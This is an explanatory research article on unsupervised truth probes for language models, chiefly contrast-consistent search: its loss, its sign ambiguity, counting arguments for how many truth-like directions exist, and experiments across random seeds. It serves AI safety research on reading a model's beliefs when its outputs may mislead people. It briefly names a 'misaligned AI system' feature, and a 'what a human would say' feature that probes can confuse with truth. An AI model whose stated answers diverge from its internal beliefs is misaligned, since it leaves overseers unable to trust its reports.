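# How many truth-like features do unsupervised probes find in a language model?

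## Unsupervised truth probes and why the number of candidates matters

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier, trained without true/false labels, that sorts statements into two groups, ideally the true and the false, using only the numbers a language model computes while processing them. AI safety researchers took up the idea in late 2022 because such a probe might recover correct answers that a model has computed internally, even when its written answers are wrong and no person can correct them. But a model may also contain other features that behave the way truth should, and then someone has to pick out the right one.

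A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, each of these vectors has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe predicts a label from an activation. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights, scaled to length one, are the probe's direction. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites eight papers that found that truth, correctness or factuality can be read linearly from activations.

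To train most probes, a researcher labels statements as true or false and looks for weights that reproduce the labels. This works as long as the researcher knows the answers. The probe learns any mistakes in the labels, and it can't be trained this way on questions nobody can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They used the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the answer to a clear-cut question. A probe for truth has to satisfy this constraint, and a researcher can check whether it does without knowing the answers.

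### Contrast-consistent search

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" Written out with each answer in turn, it becomes a contrast pair: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe on many such pairs:

1. Collect a few hundred questions with two possible answers and turn each into a contrast pair. (The answers need not be "Yes" and "No". For film reviews they can be "Positive" and "Negative".)
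2. Feed both texts to the model and record the activation of the last token at one layer. The model's own weights stay as they are.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same, separately, for the "No" texts.
4. Train a linear probe on the results so that it gives the two halves of each pair confident, opposite values. Call its value for the "Yes" text p₊ and its value for the "No" text p₋.
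5. To answer a question, average the two readings, ½(p₊ + (1 − p₋)), and see whether the result is above 0.5.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because the two cat texts differ in their last word ("Yes" or "No") as well as in whether they are true. Only the difference in truth is of interest, but the difference in the last word is likely to be much larger. The average over all "Yes" texts mostly captures the word "Yes", so subtracting it largely removes the word's effect. If about half of the "Yes" texts are true, truth cancels out of the average, so the subtraction leaves it in place.

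This reasoning should fail for a lopsided set of questions, because the word and the truth value would then always go together. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. CCS probes did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when the set was balanced. But when every solution was incorrect, they did about as well as on the balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. The usual explanation of the subtraction is therefore at best incomplete.

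Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. For one pair the loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

and CCS averages this over all the pairs. The first term is about consistency: exactly one of the two texts is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. On its own it would be useless, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text satisfies it perfectly. The second term rules that out by requiring at least one of the two values to be near 0. It would be useless on its own too, since a probe that outputs 0 for everything makes it vanish.

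Suppose a probe gives the cat pair p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2. The values add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller value is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The averaged answer is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, a clear "Yes".

By comparison, a probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 has a consistency term of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a confidence term of 0.16, for a loss of 0.20. No other constant does better, because the loss for a constant k is 5k² − 4k + 1, which is smallest at k = 0.4.

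That makes 0.20 a useful benchmark, and Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, used it to check trained probes on held-out questions. Some probes had a loss above 0.20. They often gave high values to both halves of a pair, or low values to both, but their answers were mostly right. For example, if p₊ = 0.95 and p₋ = 0.90, the loss is very high, about 1.53, but the averaged answer is 0.525, which still counts as "Yes". A probe can therefore be accurate without being very truth-like in the sense that the loss defines, so a count of truth-like features may depend on whether it requires accuracy or a low loss.

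### One bit that the loss cannot supply

Suppose instead that a probe gives the cat pair p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.9. The loss is still 0.05, because swapping the two values doesn't change it. But the averaged answer is now 0.15, so the probe classifies cats as non-mammals. A probe that swaps the values on every pair has the same loss as the first probe but is wrong wherever the first was right.

The natural way to reverse a linear probe is to flip the sign of its weights and constant, which turns each output p into 1 − p. The cat pair then gets 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.02, even though the reversed probe is wrong about cats. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, traced this to the confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They replaced it with min(p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊, 1 − p₋)², which gives the probe and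 its reverse the same loss of 0.02. The original bias towards low outputs had nothing to do with truth, so it could not reliably show which probe was the right way round.

CCS therefore splits questions into two groups without determining which group is "Yes". Making that choice requires one bit of information from outside the loss. Burns and colleagues used the test labels, scoring both readings of each probe and reporting the better one. Later researchers have mostly done something similar. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, includes a version of CCS that uses training labels only to choose which group is "Yes".

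A probe scored this way can never fall below 50% accuracy, and Roger pointed out that even untrained probes with random directions average about 75% on some easy datasets. The baseline should therefore be random probes scored by the same rule, and CCS does beat them.

Burns and colleagues also described a way to get the bit that determines which group is the true one without labels, though they did not test it. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different groups. Then one is true and the other false, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. Whichever group the probe puts it in is therefore the false group. This works only if the model represents the truth of combined statements along the same direction as the truth of simple ones, and the bit still comes from a further rule of logic outside the CCS loss.

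One easy question with a known answer, such as the one about cats, is still enough to determine the sign of a reasonably accurate probe.

The same paper introduced a simpler relative of CCS, the top principal component method, which has no such loss. It takes the difference between the two centred activations of each pair and uses the direction along which those differences vary most as its probe. It sorts questions by whether their difference falls above or below zero on that direction, and the sign is arbitrary here too.

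Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy and the top principal component method 70.1%. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. So the unsupervised probes found something related to the right answers, but they missed much of what a linear probe could read from those activations.

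CCS dates from 2022. The paper that introduced it called the work a "proof of concept", and Collin Burns, its first author, described the method as a prototype. Newer unsupervised methods do better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents one that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. It scored 77% against 67% for CCS on school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. CCS directions can also be fragile. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), they carried over fairly well to new questions asked on their own, but often did worse than chance on the same sort of question after a long conversation. CCS is still worth studying in detail mainly because researchers have used it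 more than any other method to look for several truth-like features in one model.

### Burns's plan for listing the candidates

The CCS loss does not refer to truth, and Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, observe that the consistency CCS relies on should hold for any feature with two values. An especially worrying example is what a human would say, which is useful for a model to represent if it is trained to predict human writing. This feature is consistent in the same way as truth, since a human who would call one half of a contrast pair true would normally call the other half false. The two features give the same answer to "Are cats mammals?" and differ only where people are wrong or ignorant, which is where an unsupervised probe would be most valuable.

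Burns saw this problem in 2022 and proposed a way round it for future models that know more than people do. The proposal rests on three hypotheses:

1. A model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. A search built on something like CCS can find all of them.
3. One of them is the model's own belief about whether the statement is true.

If all three hold, the search returns a short list with the model's belief somewhere on it, and what remains is to choose.

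Burns argued that the list of truth-like features would be short because few of them would be useful to a model. When processing an arbitrary question, a model might well benefit from representing whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it is. It would hardly benefit from representing whether Bill Gates would think it is, unless the prompt mentioned him. To find the whole list, Burns suggested running the search once, then searching again for a low-loss feature uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

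The third hypothesis needs its own argument, because a model could know a great deal and still not work out whether a given sentence is true. Burns and colleagues had listed this among the limits of CCS, which requires that the model be able to judge the statement and actually do so while processing it. Burns responded with a thought experiment in which a very capable model sees a series of hard questions, all answered correctly. The model should predict that the next answer will also be correct, and to do that it has to represent correctness. Burns put the chance that this holds at roughly 75 to 80%, but most of that probability depends on researchers being able to adjust the prompt or the training to make it hold.

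Picking one candidate out of N takes log₂ N bits of information, because each bit halves the list. Burns usually imagined 1 to 3 bits, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably be manageable.

In the simplest case there are only two candidates, the model's belief and "what a human would say". Burns proposed separating them with questions that no human can answer. On those questions, the human feature should be near 50/50, while the model's belief should be confident. People are often confident and wrong, which could make the human feature confident too, but Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people plainly have no opinion. A third candidate, what a misaligned AI system would say, looked harder to distinguish from the model's belief, and Burns only sketched a way to do it.

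The bits needed to choose between candidates are much harder to get than the bit that fixes the sign. The cat question fixes a probe's sign, but choosing between candidates that all answer it correctly requires a question on which they disagree. If they disagree because people are mistaken about the answer, human labels will favour the wrong candidate. Choosing correctly then requires a test that works without labels, which Burns tried to find, and such a test will sometimes fail.

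A small calculation shows how this adds up. Suppose every bit comes from a separate test that gives the right result 95% of the time, and that the tests fail independently. (The 95% is purely for illustration.)

| Candidates | Bits needed | Chance that every test is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 3 | 86% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 60% |
| 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | 100 | 0.6% |

Repeating the tests would improve these odds, as long as the repeats don't all fail for the same reason. The first three rows partly support Burns's optimism, since going from eight candidates to a thousand requires only seven more bits.

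The search has to find the candidates one at a time, so the compute it needs grows with their number rather than with the logarithm of their number. A thousand searches for a linear probe are feasible, but if there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the plan fails because nobody can list them all, however good the method for choosing among them.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about the number of truth-like features and expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and people. Roger found more than 20 mutually orthogonal probes with similar accuracy in the same model. Burns replied that the original paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that it would be more interesting to know how many of those probes sort statements differently.

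Some researchers still share the hope behind the plan, although CCS is no longer a leading method. Canavan and colleagues combined the outputs of many unsupervised probes, reasoning that if the most prominent concept in a dataset is not the wanted one, another concept the probes find might be. The combinations performed better with some distracting features, but none did so reliably.

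## How many truth-like solutions could exist in principle

There are 2ᴺ ways to label N questions "yes" or "no", so ten questions have 1,024 possible labellings and 500 questions have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Only one labelling is correct for every question. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss rules out none of the others.

### Zero loss for any labelling

Their first theorem starts from any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, whether or not the rule has anything to do with truth. For example, h could be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The averaged answer is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)), which equals h. The probe therefore has zero loss even though it sorts questions by whether they mention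 an animal.

The probe with zero loss computes the exclusive-or of two features, "the question mentions an animal" and "the text ends in No". It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present. An animal detector would instead output 1 for both halves of the cat pair, which gives a loss of 1² + 1² = 2.

| Text | Mentions an animal | Ends in "No" | Probe output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
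| Are cats mammals? No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On these two questions the probe happens to be right. On "Are cats reptiles?" it answers "Yes", and its loss is still zero.

This recipe produces a truth probe when h is 1 for questions whose correct answer is "Yes", because a text in a contrast pair is true when its last word matches the correct answer. The loss does not depend on which h is used.

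A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the function that turns its score into a probability only approaches those values. Its loss is therefore never exactly zero, and one might hope that truth does best among the losses that real probes reach. The second theorem removes that hope. Take any probe and any labelling g. Wherever the probe's answer agrees with g, leave its outputs alone. Wherever it disagrees, replace each output p with 1 − p. (Farquhar and colleagues write the new output as p ⊕ [f ⊕ g], where f is the probe's own yes/no answer and a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a extends exclusive-or to values between 0 and 1.)

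Neither the replacement nor reversing a whole probe changes their symmetric version of the loss. But the replacement can flip each question separately, so with N questions, every probe belongs to a family of 2ᴺ probes that have the same loss but all answer differently.

### Why the theorems do not settle the linear case

Both theorems concern probes of unlimited complexity. Farquhar and colleagues concede that training may not find such probes in practice, and that the type of probe used may be unable to represent them. This limitation matters because CCS normally uses a linear probe, which applies the same weights to every question and has no obvious way to flip its outputs on an arbitrary subset of questions.

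In the animal example, a linear probe could not compute the exclusive-or if the only relevant numbers in the activations were A and B, where A is 1 if the text mentions an animal, B is 1 if it ends in "No", and each is 0 otherwise. The probe's score would be w₁A + w₂B + c. It would have to be positive when (A, B) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and negative when (A, B) is (0, 0) or (1, 1). But the first two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the last two, so the same sum would have to be both positive and negative.

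A linear probe can find the exclusive-or of A and B only if the model has already computed it and stored it as a third number. With all three numbers, a linear probe can compute any yes/no function of A and B. Likewise, a probe can find truth only if the model has computed whether the last word matches the correct answer. Models evidently do this on many questions. They also seem to compute some irrelevant features, since Farquhar and colleagues obtained probes for random words they had added to the prompts.

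Subtracting the averages removes B, which is the same for all the "Yes" texts. It doesn't remove these exclusive-ors, because among the "Yes" texts the exclusive-or equals A, which varies from question to question.

### Counting labellings for a linear probe

When the training set is small, a linear probe with enough weights can fit almost any labelling of almost any activations, so it is not limited to labellings that the model has learned to represent.

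Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the centred activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts of pair i, each a vector of d numbers. The probe gives them the scores w·aᵢ + c and w·bᵢ + c, which it then converts to probabilities. Choose any labelling, set c to 0, and look for weights w that satisfy

w·aᵢ = tᵢ and w·bᵢ = −tᵢ

for every pair, where tᵢ is positive if the label is "yes" and negative if it is "no". These are 2N linear equations in d unknowns. Suppose that 2N is at most d and that the original activations are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Without centring, the equations would then have a solution for any choice of tᵢ.

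Centring makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, so their scores must also sum to zero, and the same holds for the "No" activations. The tᵢ must therefore sum to zero too. This is possible whenever the labelling contains both a "yes" and a "no", because the smaller group can have larger scores. Centring therefore excludes only the all-"yes" and all-"no" labellings, in which every tᵢ has the same sign. Bringing back the constant c doesn't allow them either, because c would need opposite signs for the "Yes" and "No" texts.

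The activations of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model used in much of the work on CCS, have 1,024 numbers. A training set of 500 pairs gives 1,000 equations, which is within the limit. If we label 300 random pairs "yes" and the other 200 "no", a probe can give the first group a score of 5 and the second a score of −7.5, so that the totals cancel (300 × 5 = 200 × 7.5). The two members of each pair get opposite scores, so their probabilities add up to 1 and the consistency term is exactly zero. For example, a score of 5 becomes a probability of 0.993 and a score of −5 becomes 0.007. The average loss is about 0.00003, compared with 0.20 for the best constant guess, even though the labels are random. The same calculation works for all but two of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible labellings.

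More data makes this harder. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, gives the number of ways in which a flat boundary through the origin can divide M points in general position in d dimensions. (For M larger than d, general position means that any d of the points are linearly independent.) The number is

2 × [C(M−1, 0) + C(M−1, 1) + … + C(M−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This equals 2ᴹ, every possible division, as long as M is at most d. At M = 2d it is exactly half of 2ᴹ, and beyond that the share falls very quickly.

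For CCS there are 2N points, two per pair. Near-zero loss requires the halves of every pair to fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and only 2ᴺ of the 2²ᴺ possible divisions do that. If the activations were random, with no structure at all, each of those divisions would be as likely to be achievable as any other. The expected number of labellings with near-zero loss would then be Cover's number divided by 2ᴺ. For 1,024 dimensions this gives the following (ignoring centring and the constant c, which matter little here):

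| Training pairs | Labellings expected to reach near-zero loss |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | all 2⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²³, half of the total |
| 2,048 | about 2¹²⁷⁰ |
| 4,000 | about 2⁴¹⁰ |
| 5,000 | far less than one |

The expected number drops below one at roughly 4.5 pairs per dimension, or about 4,650 pairs for UnifiedQA and 18,600 for GPT-J, which has 4,096 dimensions. A labelling that still has a low loss on a much larger dataset probably reflects some regularity in the activations rather than an accident of fitting. With a few hundred pairs, a low training loss is almost no evidence of such a regularity.

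In practice CCS does overfit. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger gave this as the reason for its high losses on held-out questions. Removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, made those losses much higher. Roger recommended using more data or a stronger penalty.

But the probes were still mostly right on new questions, whereas a probe fitted to a random labelling of the training pairs would be right about half the time. So training favours some of the 2⁵⁰⁰ solutions over others. One likely reason is that some solutions need much larger weights. If the two halves of each pair lie 10 units apart along some direction, a weight of 1 gives them scores of 5 and −5. To fit a random labelling, a probe has to rely on small leftover differences between the pairs. If those are only 0.1 units, the weight has to be 100, which takes longer to reach by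 gradual adjustment and incurs a larger penalty.

This favours features that vary a lot, which may or may not include truth. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that the outcome could depend on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm or the model, and that no robust argument shows that any of these will lead to knowledge. The loss alone therefore sets no useful limit on the number of candidates. Any limit has to come from the structure of the model's activations and how the optimiser searches them.

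### Two meanings of "feature"

Some ways of representing facts allow an enormous number of solutions, however much data there is. In the online discussion of Burns's plan, one commenter imagined a model that gives each fact its own dimension. Asserting fact i produces an activation with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and denying it produces a −1 in the same position. Any direction whose entries are all +1 or −1 gives every fact and its denial opposite scores of equal size. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ such directions, and all of them have a loss near zero once the weights are scaled up. For GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, that would be about 10¹²³³ directions.

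The commenter doubted that any real model stores facts this way, but thought a milder version was likely. A model might store facts in groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and later form a feature for truth by combining those groups instead of starting from scratch.

Suppose there are three groups of questions, on geography, climate and medicine, each with its own dimension. The direction (1, 1, 1) tracks truth. The direction (1, −1, 1) satisfies the loss just as well, but it is wrong about every climate question. There are 2³ = 8 such directions. A geography question with a known answer fixes only the first sign, so each group needs a separate bit. The commenter expected the exponent to be in the hundreds for real models, but thought that thousands of bits might still be enough to identify the right candidate.

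Another participant replied that the number of features can't grow exponentially with d, because a network can't have more features than its parameters can specify. The number of parameters grows roughly as d² log d, since a layer's weight matrices have about d² entries and the best number of layers grows with log d. For d = 4,096, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, d² log d is about 200 million. Picking out one of that many features takes only 28 bits, but listing them all one search at a time would still be a huge job.

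The disagreement is mostly about the word "feature". The first commenter meant any direction with a low CCS loss, while the second meant something closer to an independent quantity that the network represents. In the second sense, the number of features grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. The three-group model has three features in this stricter sense and eight truth-like directions. The extra directions take up none of the model's parameters, because the probe produces them by choosing which of the same three numbers to add and which to subtract.

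Burns's plan can work only if both numbers are small. The hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features uses the stricter sense. But a search for low-loss directions finds features in the looser sense, so it could return a very long list even if the hypothesis is true. The first commenter suggested that CCS might improve if it accepted only features in the stricter sense, but did not know what condition would select them.

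A layer's width doesn't limit the stricter number much either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) bounds the number of neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once and a linear readout must recover each one. Up to constant factors, k² log m neurons are enough, and at least (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. For a fixed k, squaring the number of features only doubles the number of neurons that suffice, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. This doesn't refute the argument from parameters, which concerns what the weights can compute rather than what one layer can store.

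The k² term matters more for truth-like features. A layer that stores far more features than it has neurons can have only a few of them active on any one input. That is compatible with Burns's guess that a model represents just a couple of viewpoints on an arbitrary question, and equally with a model that stores many viewpoints but has only a few active on each prompt. In the second case, the total number of viewpoints would grow with the variety of prompts.

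### Why training might produce a shared truth feature

The case for a small number rests on what helps a model predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer toy version of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the training text, true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. If a passage opens with a false claim, the next claim is probably false too, so a network that keeps track of this can predict the next words better.

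The network first memorised individual facts within a few steps. Over a much longer period, it then learned to linearly separate true from false statements, which reduced its prediction error. Experiments with pretrained language models supported this pattern.

A fully trained model may not represent each fact in its own dimension. Memorised facts may have nothing in common, but a network that uses the truth of one statement to predict the next needs some quantity that both statements affect. If documents were either reliable on every topic or unreliable on every topic, separate features for geography and climate would add little to a single quantity shared across topics.

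Real documents are less uniform. An article can be accurate about geography and wrong about climate, and a model trained on many such articles would predict them better if it tracked accuracy on each topic separately. The same pressure that creates a general truth feature could then create others, perhaps one for each common pattern of error in the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues call what emerges "truth subspaces", which can have more than one dimension, and they present their mechanism as one way such subspaces can arise. The mechanism makes a shared truth feature plausible, but it doesn't show that there are few other truth-like features.

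## Repeated runs from different random starting points

The easiest way to look for a second truth-like feature is to run CCS again from a different random starting point. Each run starts with random weights, set by a number called the seed, and adjusts them in small steps until the loss stops falling. If the loss has several low points, different seeds may lead to different ones.

CCS can behave this way because its confidence term pushes down whichever value of a pair is already smaller, which reinforces the initial answers given by the random starting weights. But all the questions share one set of weights, so training can't preserve every initial answer. It tends to settle on a feature that separates many pairs at once.

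A linear probe trained with labels avoids this problem because the labels fix which half of each pair should get the high value, and the usual loss then has no separate local minima. The loss for more complicated probes can have them, but with labels the effect of the starting point seems small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared several probe designs, each trained from 100 seeds. Picking the best seed instead of a typical one lowered the test loss by a median of 0.003, whereas the best design beat a simple linear one by 0.039.

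The usual way of reporting CCS hides any differences between seeds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the original paper reported only the run with the lowest loss, so its results can't show whether the other runs found something else.

### How close the directions are

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger ran CCS ten times per dataset on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. Roger then compared the directions by their cosine similarity. The sign of a CCS direction is arbitrary, so only the absolute value of the cosine matters, which is 1 for identical or opposite directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Roger concluded that CCS always finds "roughly the same direction", at least where CCS is accurate. It was accurate on the UnifiedQA datasets but, for GPT-J, only on the IMDB film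 reviews.

Roger added that a cosine of 0.4 is already quite big in spaces with so many dimensions, and it is big compared with chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.031 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for GPT-J's 4,096. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore 13 standard deviations from zero for UnifiedQA and 26 for GPT-J, so the directions from two such runs certainly have something in common.

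But a cosine of 0.4 is also an angle of 66 degrees, which is closer to a right angle than to zero. Only 16% (0.4²) of the squared length of one direction lies along the other. An average of about 0.4 over ten runs could come about in two quite different ways:

- All ten runs scatter around one common direction. Each has a cosine of 0.63 with it and departs from it in its own random way, so any two runs have a cosine of about 0.63² = 0.4. Averaging the ten directions would cancel most of the scatter and give a direction with a cosine of 0.93 to the common one.
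- Five runs find one direction exactly, and the other five find a second direction at right angles to it. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.44.

The average alone is not enough to distinguish the first case, which has one solution, from the second, which has two. Roger's conclusion fits the first case better, because in the second more than half of the pairs would have nothing in common.

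Some of the scatter may also be harmless. Schouten and Bloem note that a small dataset can leave directions along which the training activations don't vary. For example, 500 contrast pairs span at most 998 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions after centring. The loss doesn't depend on the weights along the other 3,098, so training doesn't make different runs agree on them. Two runs could therefore give identical outputs on every training text and still have a low cosine similarity.

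In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) compared CCS directions with those of 20 CCS probes on each of five datasets. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 for UnifiedQA's encoder (the half of the network that reads the question), 0.88 for its decoder (the half that writes the answer), and 0.86 for DeBERTa, another model that reads text. It was only 0.53 for GPT-Neo, a relative of GPT-J. For random probes, it was about 0.02.

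Fry and colleagues trained on only 600 pairs per dataset, few enough for the probe to fit almost any labelling. The runs mostly agreed anyway, so the optimiser must strongly prefer some solutions to others. But the results for individual datasets show that it doesn't always prefer truth. These are the figures for UnifiedQA's encoder:

| Dataset | Task | Average cosine between CCS runs | CCS accuracy | Accuracy with labels |
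| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | 0.93 | 92% | 93% |
| Amazon | Is a product review positive? | 0.96 | 94% | 95% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.81 | 52% | 89% |
| AG News | What is a news story about? | 0.51 | 53% | 95% |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.97 | 52% | 71% |

The runs agree most closely on RTE, where their accuracy is barely above chance. They have all found the same feature, but it doesn't track the correct answer. Accurate runs tend to agree, but agreement alone doesn't show that runs are accurate. Roger's selection rule would have excluded both RTE and BoolQ.

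On AG News, the average of 0.51 could mean either one scattered solution or two distinct ones.

Two probes can give mostly the same answers even when the cosine between their directions is moderate. On IMDB, CCS directions had an average cosine of 0.39 with the direction of the probe trained with labels. But the two kinds of probe were right on 92% and 93% of the reviews, so they must have given the same answer on at least 85% of them.

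### What a spread of accuracies shows

Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 seeds on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. They did this twice, once with the activations of the answer token and once with those of the full stop after it. Here are the lowest, median and highest accuracies for six of the datasets:

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
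| --- | --- | --- |
| cities | 99%, 99%, 99% | 98%, 98%, 99% |
| amazon | 94%, 94%, 94% | 92%, 93%, 93% |
| ent_bank | 84%, 86%, 87% | 48%, 93%, 94% |
| SNLI | 49%, 86%, 90% | 81%, 85%, 93% |
| COPA | 51%, 55%, 68% | 47%, 47%, 52% |
| RTE | 46%, 50%, 61% | 45%, 57%, 68% |

The cities dataset has statements about which country a city is in. SNLI asks how two sentences are logically related, and COPA asks which of two events is the likelier cause or effect of a third. (Some figures are below 50%, so Schouten and Bloem can't have scored the better of the two readings on the test questions.)

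On cities and amazon, the accuracies alone are good evidence that the runs found one solution. Two probes that are each right on 99% of the statements can differ on at most 2% of them, so all 30 runs on cities sorted the statements in almost the same way. On amazon, where accuracy was 94%, any two runs must agree on at least 88% of the reviews.

On SNLI with the answer token, by contrast, at least half of the runs were between 86% and 90% accurate, but at least one was only 49% accurate. A probe with 90% accuracy and one with 49% accuracy must give different answers to at least 41% of the questions, so CCS found at least two substantively different solutions.

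The figures don't show how many different solutions the runs found. The runs below the median could all be near 49%, which would suggest two solutions, or they could be spread evenly up to 86%, which would suggest many. Schouten and Bloem report neither the cosines between runs nor how often two runs gave the same answer. If the run at 49% had a low loss, it found another consistent feature, which would count as a candidate; otherwise, it may just have got stuck.

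For COPA, the accuracies are even less informative, because a probe that is right 51% of the time and one that is right 55% of the time could agree on anywhere from 6% to 96% of the questions. The best run reached 68%, so something related to the right answer could be found, but most runs missed it. Schouten and Bloem link the datasets with unstable results to contrast pairs that don't isolate a single feature.

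Moving the probe by a single token can also change the result. On ent_bank, all the runs were within three points of each other at the answer token. At the full stop, most did better, but at least one fell to 48%. The number of solutions that reruns find therefore depends partly on which token the researcher probes.

### Methods that depend less on the seed

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they found that k-means clustering and the top principal component method performed well and varied less across seeds than CCS. K-means starts with two random centres, assigns each pair's activation difference to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. The top principal component is the solution to a fixed equation, so the seed hardly affects the result.

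A method can vary little between runs even when the model has several truth-like features. The top principal component method, for example, returns one direction even if the activations contain several good candidates. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the prompts described a character called Alice who gave wrong answers on one topic. On that topic, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answers instead of the correct ones, although the probes differed only in their seeds. The other two methods mostly gave the correct answers, so someone who had rerun only those methods would have seen a single solution.

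This is better evidence of two solutions than the SNLI result, because Farquhar and colleagues could score the probes against Alice's answers as well as the correct ones. They could therefore tell that the inaccurate probes had found something systematic.

Methods that search for labels directly also involve chance. Internal coherence maximization, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, usually starts from eight randomly labelled examples, then adds and revises labels one at a time. Over three runs, its accuracy varied by about 0.8 points on school mathematics, 0.6 on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Accuracy after training on correct labels varied about as much, by 0.5 points on school mathematics and 1.0 on TruthfulQA.

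The researchers also varied the starting labels, using TruthfulQA and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can revise its early labels.

But the search often got stuck in a poor labelling when the researchers gave every example a random label at the start, instead of just a few. Without the rules of logic, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right, it was more likely to give every example the same label, and on the chatbot comparisons it did so almost every time. The method is therefore stable partly because its design steers it away from known bad solutions. The researchers report accuracy but not how often two runs chose the same labels. Three runs are also too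 few to reveal much, since they would miss a solution about half the time if only one run in five reached it.

### Different directions in the same subspace

Work on sparse autoencoders suggests another way to interpret a moderate cosine. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, usually called features, and reconstructs each activation by adding up a few of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained these networks on the same activations with different random seeds. For networks with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

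Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the features that don't recur across runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the features recurred in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced this last group only to about 8%.

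The directions in the unstable group rarely recurred, but the subspace they spanned did. A subspace is the set of all directions you can get by mixing a few given ones. For example, one run might find the directions north and east, and another might find northeast and northwest. The two runs have no direction in common, but both pairs span the same flat plane.

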